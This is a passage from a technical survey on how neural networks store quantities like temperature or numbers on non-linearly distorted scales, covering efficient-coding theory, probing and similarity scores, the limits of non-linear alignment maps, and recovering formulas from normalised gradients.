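Small numbers are far more common in text than large ones. Suppose that the frequency of a number s between 1 and 1,000 is proportional to 1/s, so that 200 occurs half as often as 100, and treat s as continuous. Under the information score, the slope is also proportional to 1/s, and the curve is a logarithm:

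φ(s) = log₁₀(s)/3.

Each factor of ten gets a third of the range. Under squared error the slope is proportional to s^(−1/3), which gives a power law with exponent 2/3:

φ(s) = (s^(2/3) − 1)/99.

This scale also compresses large numbers, but much less. The step from 100 to 1,000 takes up 79% of it.

Actual frequencies need not follow 1/s exactly. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a frequency proportional to s^(−0.77) to whole numbers in web text. Under the information score, that exponent gives

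φ(s) = (s^0.23 − 1)/(1000^0.23 − 1),

a power law with exponent 0.23. A logarithm is the limit of such curves as the exponent goes to zero, so 0.23 is close to it without reaching it.

| Number | Linear scale | Frequency 1/s, most information | Frequency 1/s, least squared error | Frequency s^(−0.77), most information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.333 | 0.037 | 0.179 |
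| 100 | 0.099 | 0.667 | 0.208 | 0.483 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the exponent of 0.77, the three factors of ten get 18%, 30% and 52% of the range. Cacioli writes that any frequency exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 gives an approximately logarithmic scale, but the approximation is loose at both ends. At 0.5 the curve is a square root and the first factor of ten gets only 7% of the range, while at 1.5 it gets 71%.

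The choice of objective also determines whether human units matter. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, point out that invertible changes to the quantity do not affect mutual information. If one describes the same data by log s instead of s, the cumulative distribution still assigns the same activation to each number. Squared error lacks this property. Suppose that errors matter in proportion to the number, so that being off by 1 at 10 is as bad as being off by 100 at 1,000. The error weight c(s) is then 1/s², and the slope is proportional to (s^(−2) · s^(−1))^(1/3) = 1/s, which again gives a logarithm. A logarithmic scale inside a network is therefore compatible with at least two accounts of what training optimised.

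### From one cell to a population

Ganguli and Simoncelli mainly study a population of nerve cells, each of which responds most strongly to its own preferred value. They work out how best to distribute a fixed number of cells and a fixed average number of spikes per second. To make the problem solvable, they maximise a lower bound on mutual information that is close to the true value when noise is low. In the best arrangement, the density of preferred values is proportional to p, response curves are narrower where the cells are denser, and every cell has the same peak rate. Each cell then covers an equal share of cases. If one numbers the cells in order of preferred value, a cell's number follows the cumulative distribution, as Laughlin's response curve does for a single cell.

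The theory predicts a measurable quantity, the discrimination threshold, which is the smallest change an observer can reliably detect. Under the information score, the best achievable threshold is proportional to 1/p, so a value 16 times as common as another has a threshold one sixteenth as large. Ganguli and Simoncelli's earlier paper, *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012), also derives the result for minimising the average squared threshold. The density of cells is then proportional to the square root of p, and the threshold to p^(−1/4), so a value 16 times as common has a threshold half as large. Under the cube-root rule for a single curve, it would be about 0.4 times as large. The exponents differ because the population can also redistribute its spikes, and the best solution gives lower peak rates to the cells that cover common values.

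Limiting spikes is a further constraint on cells whose response keeps rising and then levels off, because nearly all of them are active at once when the value is high. Lowering the peak rates of the cells that cover low values, or moving more of the cells to the high end, reduces the number of spikes. A penalty on large activations would similarly constrain an artificial network and influence the curve, regardless of how precisely the quantity must be known for the task.

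Ganguli and Simoncelli consider efficiency a reasonable objective for early sensory processing, which has to serve many purposes, but doubt that it explains later stages specialised for producing actions. This seriously limits how far the theory applies to trained networks, where every layer serves the training task. As in the electricity example, the penalty for errors in that task can shape the scale more than how often each value occurs.

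### Learning common values first

A more basic difficulty is that artificial networks usually have neither of the limits the derivation assumes. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, note that the image networks they studied add no noise when in use and have inner layers with more units than the image has pixels. They still found finer sensitivity to common values. They attribute this to gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

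They defined a layer's sensitivity to a quantity as the sum of the squared slopes of its units' activations. A layer containing only u would be about 17 times as sensitive to temperature at 20 °C as at 0 or 40 °C. They then showed tilted stripe patterns to three networks trained to classify photographs. Two, VGG16 and ResNet18, apply the same small filters across the whole image, while the third, a vision transformer, works largely without such filters. All three networks, like human observers, were most sensitive to changes in angle near the horizontal and the vertical, which are also the most common orientations in photographs.

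The pattern was absent in networks with random initial weights, and shuffling the weights after training destroyed it. When Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on photographs rotated by 45°, sensitivity rose at oblique angles and fell at the horizontal and vertical, but it did not simply rotate with the images. Part of the preference came from the architecture, because some networks combine neighbouring values on a rectangular grid, which alone favours horizontal and vertical lines. Colour is a cleaner test because the grid should not affect it. In ResNet18, sensitivity to hue followed the frequency of hues in the photographs, and when the group retrained it on images with every hue shifted by 90°, the sensitivity shifted to match. This is good evidence that the data cause the pattern, though sensitivity and frequency match in their peaks and general shape, not closely enough to identify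 a particular power of p.

Training alone could have this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network receives the temperature as one of five words, from "freezing" for 0 °C to "hot" for 40 °C. It has one adjustable number per word, starting at 0, with a target of T − 20. Each time a word occurs, training removes a small fraction of the remaining error in its number. Let "warm" (30 °C, target 10) make up 20% of the examples and "hot" (target 20) 5%. At one point in training, the number for "warm" is 8.6 and the number for "hot" is 7.9, so even their order is wrong. After twice as much training, they are 9.8 and 12.6. The scale now flattens at the hot end, much as u does, although nothing limits its range. When the amount of training doubles again, the number for "hot" reaches 17.3, and eventually the scale becomes straight.

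Benjamin and colleagues analyse this effect in linear networks, which have no σ. Their main example is a network that learns to reproduce small patches of photographs. The perfect solution copies every pixel, and so is equally sensitive to every pattern. But gradient descent first learns the patterns that vary most in the data, so after any finite training time the network is still more sensitive to these common patterns. This bend fades with longer training, unlike one that results from noise and a limited range.

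If a linear network receives temperature as a single number, it cannot bend the scale, because its output is affine in that number. The effect can occur only when different values reach the network through different inputs, as with the five words, or with stripes at different angles, which light up different pixels. It is therefore a plausible influence on numbers written as text and on quantities in images, but a less obvious one on sensor readings. The group also acknowledges that it cannot determine mathematically exactly which features come first in non-linear networks.

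A network can become more sensitive to common values even when they matter no more to the task than rare ones. In one experiment, a three-layer ReLU network was trained to sort stripe patterns into 60 bins by angle, with some angles up to three times as common as others. Some of the labels were erased at random, more often for the common angles, until the data set as a whole contained equal information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. However, a feature that carried no information about the labels was not learned at all, no matter how frequent it was, so frequency increases sensitivity only to features that are useful for the task.

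### Agreement between separately trained networks

If data and training shape the curve, networks that share both should develop similar curves. The three image networks developed broadly similar curves for orientation despite their different architectures. Chen and colleagues' narrow superconductor networks also agreed closely, but this is weaker evidence because their linear readouts determined the curve.

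Cacioli measured the distances between language models' activations for different numbers. In three separately developed families, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, these distances fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm. The frequencies that Cacioli measured would give an exponent of 0.23 under the information score and 0.74 under squared error, so the models compress large numbers more than either formula predicts. Because each distance is between whole lists of activations, two networks could have the same distances while their individual units had quite different curves, just as two tanh units in the same layer can level off at different temperatures.

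Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, since the study observed the number frequencies without changing them. All three families are transformers that learned from large text collections, in which small numbers presumably dominate, so either shared architecture or shared data could explain the agreement. Retraining a language model on text with altered number frequencies would help separate these explanations, as shifting the hues did for ResNet18.

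## Measuring the distortion when the human quantity is known

A researcher who has thermometer readings for the network's inputs can measure the distortion mostly by fitting curves. Interpreting the fits is harder, because several standard scores stay close to perfect even when a unit's scale is clearly non-linear, and a decoder that is flexible enough can extract a temperature from almost anything.

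### From pairs of readings to a curve

The researcher first records the activation f(x) and the temperature g(x) for many inputs x. The inputs should cover the whole range of temperatures. Humidity and other conditions should vary independently of temperature, because otherwise the researcher cannot separate their effects from the effect of temperature. If a unit encodes temperature, plotting its activation against temperature gives a thin curve, which is the graph of φ. A broad band of points means that the activation is noisy or also depends on something else.

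Three fits quantify this impression. The affine fit is a straight line. The monotone fit has the smallest squared error among all curves that never fall. It is usually computed by isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are out of order. If the activations at 29, 30, 31 and 32 °C are 0.54, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.66, isotonic regression replaces the two middle values with 0.59 each. The flexible fit, for example a chain of smoothly joined polynomials, can rise and fall as often as needed to follow the data.

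The researcher makes all three fits on one part of the data and compares their errors on the rest, because extra freedom always reduces the error on the points used for fitting. If the errors are equal, the scale is affine in Celsius, as far as one can tell given the noise. If the monotone curve has a lower error than the line and the flexible curve does not improve on it, the distortion is monotone. If the flexible curve has a clearly lower error than the other two, this suggests a fold, as in a unit that stores (T − 20)².

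Fitting in both directions is useful because each direction tests one of Wetzel's two conditions. Predicting the activation from the temperature shows whether the unit contains anything else, such as humidity, while predicting the temperature from the activation shows whether the unit has lost any information about temperature. The earlier ReLU unit passes the first test but fails the second, because it outputs zero for every temperature below 20 °C.

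Comparing a straight-line decoder with a monotone one requires a reasonable number of temperatures. Suppose both are fitted to the running example, u = tanh((T − 20)/15), at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C and tested at 5, 15, 25 and 35 °C. The straight line has a root-mean-square error of 1.5 °C. A monotone curve that joins the five points with straight segments does only slightly better, with an error of 0.9 °C. With a reading every two degrees, the monotone curve's error falls below 0.1 °C, while the line's stays above 1 °C.

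### What each number leaves out

Researchers usually report a single number instead of a plot, and the common choices differ in which changes of scale they can detect.

Pearson correlation measures how closely paired values lie along a straight line. For activations aᵢ and temperatures tᵢ with means ā and t̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

It runs from −1 to 1. An affine change to either variable leaves its size the same, though a negative multiplier reverses its sign.

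R² is the share of the target's variance that a fitted curve accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the target's variance. An R² value is meaningful only if the kind of curve is stated. For a single unit, "linear R²" means the R² of a straight line fitted to that unit's activation, which equals the squared correlation r².

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so no increasing distortion affects it.

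Mutual information, the score from efficient coding, stays the same under any invertible change, even one that scrambles the order.

Here are the results for several stored values, with the five temperatures of the running example equally common. The shuffled unit has the same five activations as u, but their order across the temperatures is −0.583, 0.870, 0, −0.870, 0.583.

| Stored value | Linear R² | Spearman | Mutual information (bits) |
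|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Fahrenheit | 1 | 1 | 2.32 |
| u | 0.98 | 1 | 2.32 |
| ((T − 20)/15)³ | 0.89 | 1 | 2.32 |
| Shuffled u | 0.02 | 0 | 2.32 |
| (T − 20)² | 0 | 0 | 1.52 |

Mutual information is the hardest of these to estimate. It is infinite for a noiseless unit and a continuous temperature, so one has to group the values into bins first. Equal-width bins make the estimate depend on the unit's scale again, because an activation that flattens out at high temperatures puts many different hot days into the same bin.

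The most misleading entry is the R² of 0.98. The best straight-line decoder for u is 20 + 21.2u, which gives 1.6, 7.7, 20, 32.3 and 38.4 °C at the five temperatures, so it is about 2.3 °C off at 30 °C. R² is high because the mean squared error of 3.2 is small compared with the temperatures' variance of 200. The decoder is much less accurate outside the fitted range. At 80 °C the activation is 0.999 and the decoder gives about 41 °C, which is roughly the highest value it can give for any activation u can produce.

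Linear R² also depends on which temperatures the researcher tests. For the same unit it is 0.998 with readings every five degrees from 10 to 30 °C, 0.98 with readings every ten degrees from 0 to 40 °C, and 0.93 with readings every ten degrees from −20 to 60 °C. A high linear R² shows that the departure from a line is small compared with the spread of the data, not that the scale is linear. The errors themselves are more informative. For u they are +1.6, −2.3, 0, +2.3 and −1.6 °C, a regular pattern that would recur in every new sample, unlike noise.

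### One unit or a whole layer

Most published work on language models tests a whole layer. A linear probe predicts the temperature from a weighted sum of all the layer's activations plus a constant, and researchers often take its success as evidence that the network stores the quantity "linearly". That may be true of the layer in a limited sense, but we can't infer the scale of any one unit from it.

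The sum of two tanh units, as shown earlier, can be much straighter than either. With a third unit, the bends cancel almost completely. If the three units are as wide as u and centred on 10, 20 and 30 °C, a linear probe with weights of about 20.5, −13.4 and 20.5 and a bias of 20 matches the temperature exactly at all five test points and is never more than half a degree off between them. With hundreds of units that level off at different temperatures, a linear probe can fit almost any smooth curve, so it could produce kelvin, inverse temperature or vapour pressure from the same layer about equally well.

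With enough units, the probe does not need smooth curves. If a layer has at least as many activations as there are distinct test values, a weighted sum can normally match any list of targets exactly. Cacioli tested language models with 4,096 activations per layer on a set of 26 numbers. A probe for the logarithm of the number reached an R² of 1.0 at every layer, so the layers could not be compared by fit. A probe for the numbers themselves, or for any other 26 values, would have fit equally well. Cacioli therefore checked the probe's direction in other ways. For instance, he tested whether the direction of greatest variation in the activations also followed the logarithm, and whether changing the activations along ten random directions had the same effect on the model's answers as changing them along the probe's direction.

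Held-out data help if the researcher holds out whole values. A probe that has seen 70 in four sentences will probably do well on a fifth sentence containing 70, even if it has only memorised where 70 lies. Tests on 60 and 80 are harder, and a test on 5,000 is harder still. The errors of a line that fits well locally show up beyond the fitted range, as with u at 80 °C.

### Decoders that do the work themselves

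A non-linear probe can fit a bent scale that a linear probe is too weak to capture, but a powerful probe can also compute the quantity on its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed how serious this problem can be in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, using a test that is stricter than ordinary probing because it changes the network's activations and checks the output.

The test compares a network with a proposed algorithm. For the electricity network, the algorithm might be "compute T, then compute demand from T". The researcher runs the network on one day at 20 °C and another at 40 °C, then copies the part of the activations thought to hold T from the hot run into the cold one. If the proposal is right, the predicted demand should rise from 40 to 60 megawatts. The share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Since T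 may be spread over many units, the researcher first passes the layer's activations through an invertible function, called an alignment map, then swaps some of the resulting coordinates and converts the result back into activations. The map is trained to make the swaps match the algorithm's answers as closely as possible.

Everything depends on which maps one allows. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction there is always a map that matches any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

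- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- every layer has some setting that leads to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the network in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

If no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute what the algorithm would do on that input and output new activations that produce the same result, so all the interesting computation takes place in the map.

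They then tested whether training would find such a map, since an existence proof does not show that it would. Their first network had three layers of 16 units and learned to judge whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, either both equal or both unequal. They compared maps that left the units unchanged, linear maps, and non-linear maps built from an invertible neural network. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would ordinarily suggest that the intermediate results are no longer there in usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy did not drop. More worryingly, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

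The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from throughout training. In each test sentence, one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before the first step. The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly along with the model's own performance.

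The maps also did well on ordinary held-out examples, but they failed when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training. Held-out data that contains only new combinations of old values is therefore not enough to expose the trick.

The dilemma of the title is that linear maps may miss what a network stores on a curved scale, unrestricted maps can find anything in any network, and nobody has a principled rule for how much to restrict them. An earlier debate about probes, which Sutter and colleagues review, also ended without such a rule. Proposals included checking how well a probe can learn random labels and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers find linear maps from brain recordings to models too permissive and others find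 them too restrictive.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, and add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Suppose this unit holds g = −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while a direction the model uses holds n = −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A linear map can use the coordinates g + n and g − n, which are −4 and −2 for "man". For "woman", g + n is 2. Replacing only the first coordinate of "man" with this value gives 2 and −2, which convert back to g = 0 and n = 2. The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if gender controlled number, although the gender unit affects nothing. The group found such spurious features in real models, on a grammatical task and on two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more general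 than rotations.

For a single unit, the fit can be restricted much more tightly, to a monotone curve from one activation to one quantity. This removes most of the danger, because a monotone curve has to keep the activations in order and so cannot act as a lookup table. If an activation is unrelated to temperature, the best rising curve through 100 days accounts for only about 4% of the temperature's variance on average, even on the days used for fitting, whereas an unrestricted function could match all 100 exactly. A monotone curve can still undo any continuous distortion that satisfies Wetzel's conditions.

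Even with this restriction, a unit that is exactly linear in vapour pressure also has a perfect monotone fit to temperature. No amount of data will favour one description over the other, because each quantity determines the other. A unit that tracks a quantity that merely rises and falls with temperature in the data set, like the entropy of a sealed gas, will also pass. The fit also does not show that later layers use the unit. The restriction protects against memorisation only if the unit is chosen in advance. If the researcher first searches a layer of 4,096 activations for the weighted sum with the best monotone fit, the choice of weights again gives the fit enough freedom to memorise the data.

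### Scores for a set of learned variables

Researchers studying identifiability have to judge many variables at once, and they usually do so with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They compute the absolute correlation between every learned variable and every true one, pair the variables one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. If one unit correlates at 0.99 with temperature and 0.20 with humidity, and another at 0.10 with temperature and 0.95 with humidity, the best pairing gives an MCC of 0.97. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the score to 2016 work by Hyvärinen and Morioka.

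MCC has a Pearson and a Spearman version, which suit different theorems. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an electrical circuit whose learned variables are the tanh of the temperature, the cube of the resistance, the cube root of the current and the hyperbolic sine of the voltage. If a theorem guarantees recovery up to a curve for each variable, this is complete success, and the Spearman version gives 1. The Pearson version gives less than 1. In principle the gap between the two scores measures the bend, but it is very insensitive, since u would score 0.992 on Pearson.

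A high MCC can also arise for reasons unrelated to recovery. Suppose temperature T and humidity H are uncorrelated and have been rescaled to have the same spread. One unit stores T + H/2 and another stores H + T/2. Neither unit encodes one quantity alone, yet the MCC is 0.89. If T and H instead have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC of the same two units rises to 0.99. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score of such a mixture approaches 1 as the correlation approaches perfect.

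The pairing step adds a further bias, because it picks the best of many candidates. If m activations are pure noise and there are n examples, the best correlation with a given quantity grows roughly like √(2 log m / n). For 4,096 activations and 300 examples, that is a little over 0.2. In one of the group's simulations, with half as many activations as examples, random numbers had an MCC of 0.83. They advise also computing every score for a random representation of the same size, and distrusting MCC when there are more than about a tenth as many activations as examples. Held-out linear R² did not have this problem. Of 62 papers they reviewed, 25 relied on MCC and 9 on R².

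Neither version of MCC suits a quantity that a network encodes across several activations. If one unit stores the sine of an angle and another the cosine, the two together determine the angle, but MCC matches the angle with only one of them. Methods that fit a curve in many dimensions do not require this one-to-one matching.

Another approach measures how powerful a decoder has to be to recover the true quantities. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) extends an older set of three scores. Disentanglement is 1 if each learned variable helps to predict only one true quantity. Completeness is 1 if each true quantity needs only one learned variable. Informativeness is 1 if the best available probe predicts every quantity without error. *DCI-ES* adds the size of the representation and a score called explicitness, which is meant for cases where the information is present but hard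 to extract.

To compute explicitness, one trains probes of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T, such as networks of growing width or decision trees of growing depth, and plots the test loss of each. This is the loss-capacity curve. Let A be the area between this curve and a horizontal line at the lowest loss the representation ever reaches. Then

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where ℓ_b is the loss of a trivial guess, such as always predicting the mean, and ℓ* is the best conceivable loss, usually zero. If the simplest probe already does as well as any other, A is zero and E is 1. If the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows, E is 0.

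In the running example, let capacity be the number of straight pieces in the decoder, and compare one piece with three. The loss, measured as a share of the variance, is 0.016 with one piece. With three it is zero at the five temperatures, because corners at 10 and 30 °C are enough. The trivial guess has a loss of 1. A is then 0.016, the denominator is 1, and E is 0.98, which equals the linear R². A moderate bend therefore barely lowers explicitness, the same weakness that R² has.

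E should also be reported alongside informativeness. A unit that stores (T − 20)² doesn't help any probe predict temperature over this range. The loss is equally high at every capacity, so A is zero and E is 1, a perfect score.

Together, though, the scores distinguish cases that MCC treats as the same. Eastwood and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the probe, a representation with disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal to 1 recovers the variables up to reordering and an invertible function of each. If explicitness is also 1 and the simplest probe is linear, those functions can at most change a variable's sign, once every variable has been rescaled to the same mean and spread. A representation that scores 1 on the first three measures but below 1 on explicitness therefore has the right variables on non-linearly distorted scales.

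For whole layers, explicitness has the same limitation as a linear probe. On photographs of a robot arm with seven varying factors, an autoencoder with 10 units had an informativeness of 0.99 and an explicitness of 0.72. With 500 units, the scores were 1.0 and 0.93. Explicitness likely rose because a linear probe on 500 activations has far more weights, so the individual units need not respond any more linearly to the factors.

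### Scores that put a name to a unit

Much interpretability research works in the opposite direction, starting from a unit and looking for a verbal description, such as "dogs" or "hot weather". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes this as a search for the concept most similar to the unit, where a concept is a function that gives each input a probability that the description applies. This set-up includes no human quantity such as temperature in degrees Celsius, and most of the similarity scores also discard the scale of the unit's activation.

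To compute many of these scores, researchers first mark the highest activations, say the top 5%, as "on" and the rest as "off". Recall is then the share of "on" inputs to which the description applies. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that are both "on" and described by the number that are either. No increasing distortion can alter such a score, because it does not change which days are in the top 5%. The other 95% of activations could take any values below the cut-off and the score would stay the same. A linear thermometer, the unit u and a unit that responds only above 35 °C might all receive the label "very hot day". Another common score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept has a higher activation than one without it. It depends on the order of all the activations but not on their spacing.

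Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores by randomly deleting half of a concept's correct labels or adding wrong ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two scores that combine precision with recall (F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall alone failed, since "animal" gets a perfect score for a unit that responds only to pets. These checks concern whether a description is too broad or too narrow, not scale, and three of the five scores that passed depend only on the order of the activations or on a cut-off.

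Correlation does use magnitudes, but with a yes-or-no concept it favors units that distort the underlying quantity more severely. For days at 5, 15, 25 and 35 °C and the concept "warmer than 20 °C", the Pearson correlation with the labels is 0.89 for the true temperature, 0.93 for u, and 0.999 for tanh((T − 20)/3), which is nearly a switch. A description chosen in this way can be correct about what a unit responds to but hide the fact that its response is graded.

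### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between a layer's activations with the distances that a hypothesis predicts. The researcher computes the distance between activations for every pair of inputs and enters the results in a table, the dissimilarity matrix. A second table contains the predicted distances, for example the difference in degrees Celsius or in the logarithm of the temperature. The score is the correlation between the two tables, usually Spearman's.

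This score works with ranks, but it can detect a non-linear distortion because a monotone distortion can change the order of distances while preserving the order of values. In u, the distance from 0 to 10 °C is half the distance from 10 to 20 °C, whereas in Celsius they are equal. Over the ten pairs of the five temperatures, the Spearman correlation between the distances in u and in Celsius is 0.97, compared with exactly 1 for the values themselves. For the cubed scale, the correlation between distances is 0.88. The triplet loss was sensitive to spacing for the same reason.

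Cacioli's 26 numbers give 325 distances, which are not independent because each number contributes to 25 of them. The standard significance test for such data is the Mantel test, which shuffles the labels of the 26 numbers many times (Cacioli used 10,000 shuffles) and counts how often a shuffled table of distances matches the hypothesis at least as well as the real one.

Rotating the activations or adding a constant to all of them does not change the distances, and the tables have the same size however many units a layer has. This makes the method convenient for comparing networks, but it also means the result does not describe any individual unit. The result can also disagree with a linear probe on the same layer. If a layer has two activations, 10u and T/100, then between 0 and 40 °C the first varies by about 17 and the second by 0.4, so the distances follow the bent scale almost perfectly.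 A linear probe can still recover Celsius exactly by ignoring the first activation and multiplying the second by 100. Cacioli offers a related explanation for a dispute about numbers in language models, in which studies of spacing reported a logarithmic scale and a study with linear probes reported a linear one.

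## Recovering a formula without knowing the distortion

To plot a hidden unit's distortion, a researcher has to know which human quantity the unit encodes and have measurements of it. If a network has learned something new, nobody has those measurements. Wetzel, and later Patel and Wetzel, developed a way to search for the quantity's formula without knowing the distortion. Their method uses the direction in which the activation rises fastest.

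### Comparing latent units with a guess

Before this, researchers mostly guessed what a unit might store and plotted its activations against the guess. SciNet, which Iten, Metger and colleagues introduced in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), is an example. Its encoder compresses a series of observations into a few latent units. Its decoder takes their activations and a question, such as a future time, and predicts the answer. A term in the loss encourages the latent units to be statistically independent.

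In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum and had to predict its position at other times. After training, one of its three latent units depended almost linearly on the damping factor, another depended almost linearly on the spring constant, and the third barely changed. The predictions were off by less than 2% of the amplitude.

These plots are only weak evidence against strong distortion, because the spring constant ran only from 5 to 10 kg/s². With weak damping, the pendulum's frequency is roughly proportional to the square root of the spring constant, and over this range a square root departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. A unit that stored the frequency would therefore look almost linear in the spring constant too.

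In another test, SciNet had to predict the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. Its latent activations could change from one week to the next only by the addition of a learned constant. The trained network stored weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. In the simulation, which used circular orbits, these angles grow by the same amount every week. If the network stored these sums on a bent scale, the weekly steps would generally be unequal, and adding a constant would not work. The straight scale therefore follows from the restriction that Iten and colleagues built into the network.

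Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that this practice requires a hypothesis about the parameters and works only if the network has stored them separately. Knowledge of the answer can also enter at a later stage. For example, *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes a search for a formula for a system's energy in which the known energy is the target and the list of candidate terms already includes the right ones. The paper warns that this is not unsupervised discovery. Iten and colleagues suggested using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits given numbers, to interpret less familiar representations.

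### What the gradient keeps

Suppose that a unit computes f(x) = φ(g(x)) and that x consists of several numbers. The gradient ∇f lists the slopes of f, one for each input. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x).

The factor φ′(g(x)) is a single number, so it stretches or shrinks all the slopes equally. Dividing each gradient by its own length removes the factor, except for its sign:

∇f/‖∇f‖ = ± ∇g/‖∇g‖.

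The sign is plus if φ rises and minus if it falls. Wherever the gradient is not zero, the normalised gradient therefore depends on g but not on the shape of φ.

Temperature provides an example, because the temperature of a simple gas in kelvin is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its particles. Take a toy gas of two equal particles that move along a line with velocities v₁ and v₂. Its temperature is proportional to s = v₁² + v₂². At v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 4, four possible units have these gradients:

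| Stored value | Gradient | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|
| v₁² + v₂² | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ln(v₁² + v₂²) | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| −(v₁² + v₂²) | (−6, −8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| v₁² + 2v₂² | (6, 16) | (0.35, 0.94) |

Taking the logarithm makes the gradient 25 times shorter but does not change its direction. The gradient of the running example, u = tanh((T − 20)/15), would also point along (0.6, 0.8) if the network computed T from these velocities. The last unit stores a different quantity, and its gradient points in a different direction.

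The same fact can be seen geometrically in a function's level sets, which are sets of inputs that give the function the same value. The gradient at each point is at right angles to the level set through that point. For the toy gas, the level sets are circles around the point where both particles are at rest. A distortion changes the number attached to each circle without moving the circles, like relabelling the heights on a contour map.

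Wetzel expresses this through equivalence classes, sets of functions that count as the same for some purpose. One class contains every continuously differentiable function f that encodes g through a continuously differentiable φ. Another contains every f for which, at each point of the data domain, the gradients of f and g either point in the same direction or are both zero. Wetzel argues that the two classes are identical if the domain is closed and bounded and has no holes. If so, one can test whether f encodes g by comparing gradients point by point, without finding φ.

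Wetzel's gradient condition has no ± sign, so taken literally it excludes a decreasing φ. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues had already derived the relation with the sign in *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020). They were looking for the formula behind a table of data and trained a network on it only to get smooth gradients. Their score is the same whether two gradients point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Wetzel's version gives opposite directions the worst possible score, but this is easy to fix because the search can put a minus sign in front of the formula.

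Udrescu and colleagues also consider functions in which only some of the inputs combine into a single number. Suppose a unit's activation depends on the two velocities through s, and separately on humidity. This unit does not encode temperature by Wetzel's definition, but the vector of its slopes with respect to v₁ and v₂ still points along (v₁, v₂), up to sign, at every humidity. One can therefore detect that the velocities enter through a single quantity before having a formula for it, and then recover the formula even though the unit also responds to another input.

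### Train, take gradients, search

The researcher first trains a network and chooses a unit, then computes the unit's gradient with respect to the network's inputs at many data points and normalises each gradient. Finally, they use a search program to look for a short formula whose normalised gradients point the same way as the unit's.

The score for a candidate formula is the average squared difference between its normalised gradients and the unit's. Both have length one, so at a point where the angle between them is θ,

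‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ.

This loss is 0 for equal directions, 2 for directions at right angles and 4 for opposite ones. For v₁² + 2v₂² in the table above, the cosine with the correct direction is 0.96 and the loss at that point is 0.08.

Wetzel adapted PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program, to compare gradients instead of function values. PySR represents each formula as a tree of operations and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines formulas and favours those with a low loss. Wetzel allowed formulas to contain the input variables, numerical constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and the exponential function, with at most 30 nodes per tree.

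The search produces a Pareto front, a list of formulas in which each more complex formula has a lower loss than the simpler ones before it. Wetzel found the correct formula most often at the point where one more step in complexity reduced the loss the most.

A final sigmoid (an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1) makes no difference in theory, because it is part of φ, but it can cause rounding problems on a computer. Where the curve is almost flat, the gradient is tiny, and normalising it magnifies rounding errors. For u, the activation, stored with the usual 32 bits, rounds to exactly 1 above about 155 °C, and a gradient calculated from that value is zero and so has no direction. Wetzel therefore removes the classifier's final sigmoid before taking gradients and discards points where the original output is within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. One can treat a tanh unit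 in the same way, because the weighted sum inside the tanh encodes the same quantity. Wetzel also advises against ReLU, whose corner disturbs the gradients, and uses ELU, a smoother function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative x with eˣ − 1.

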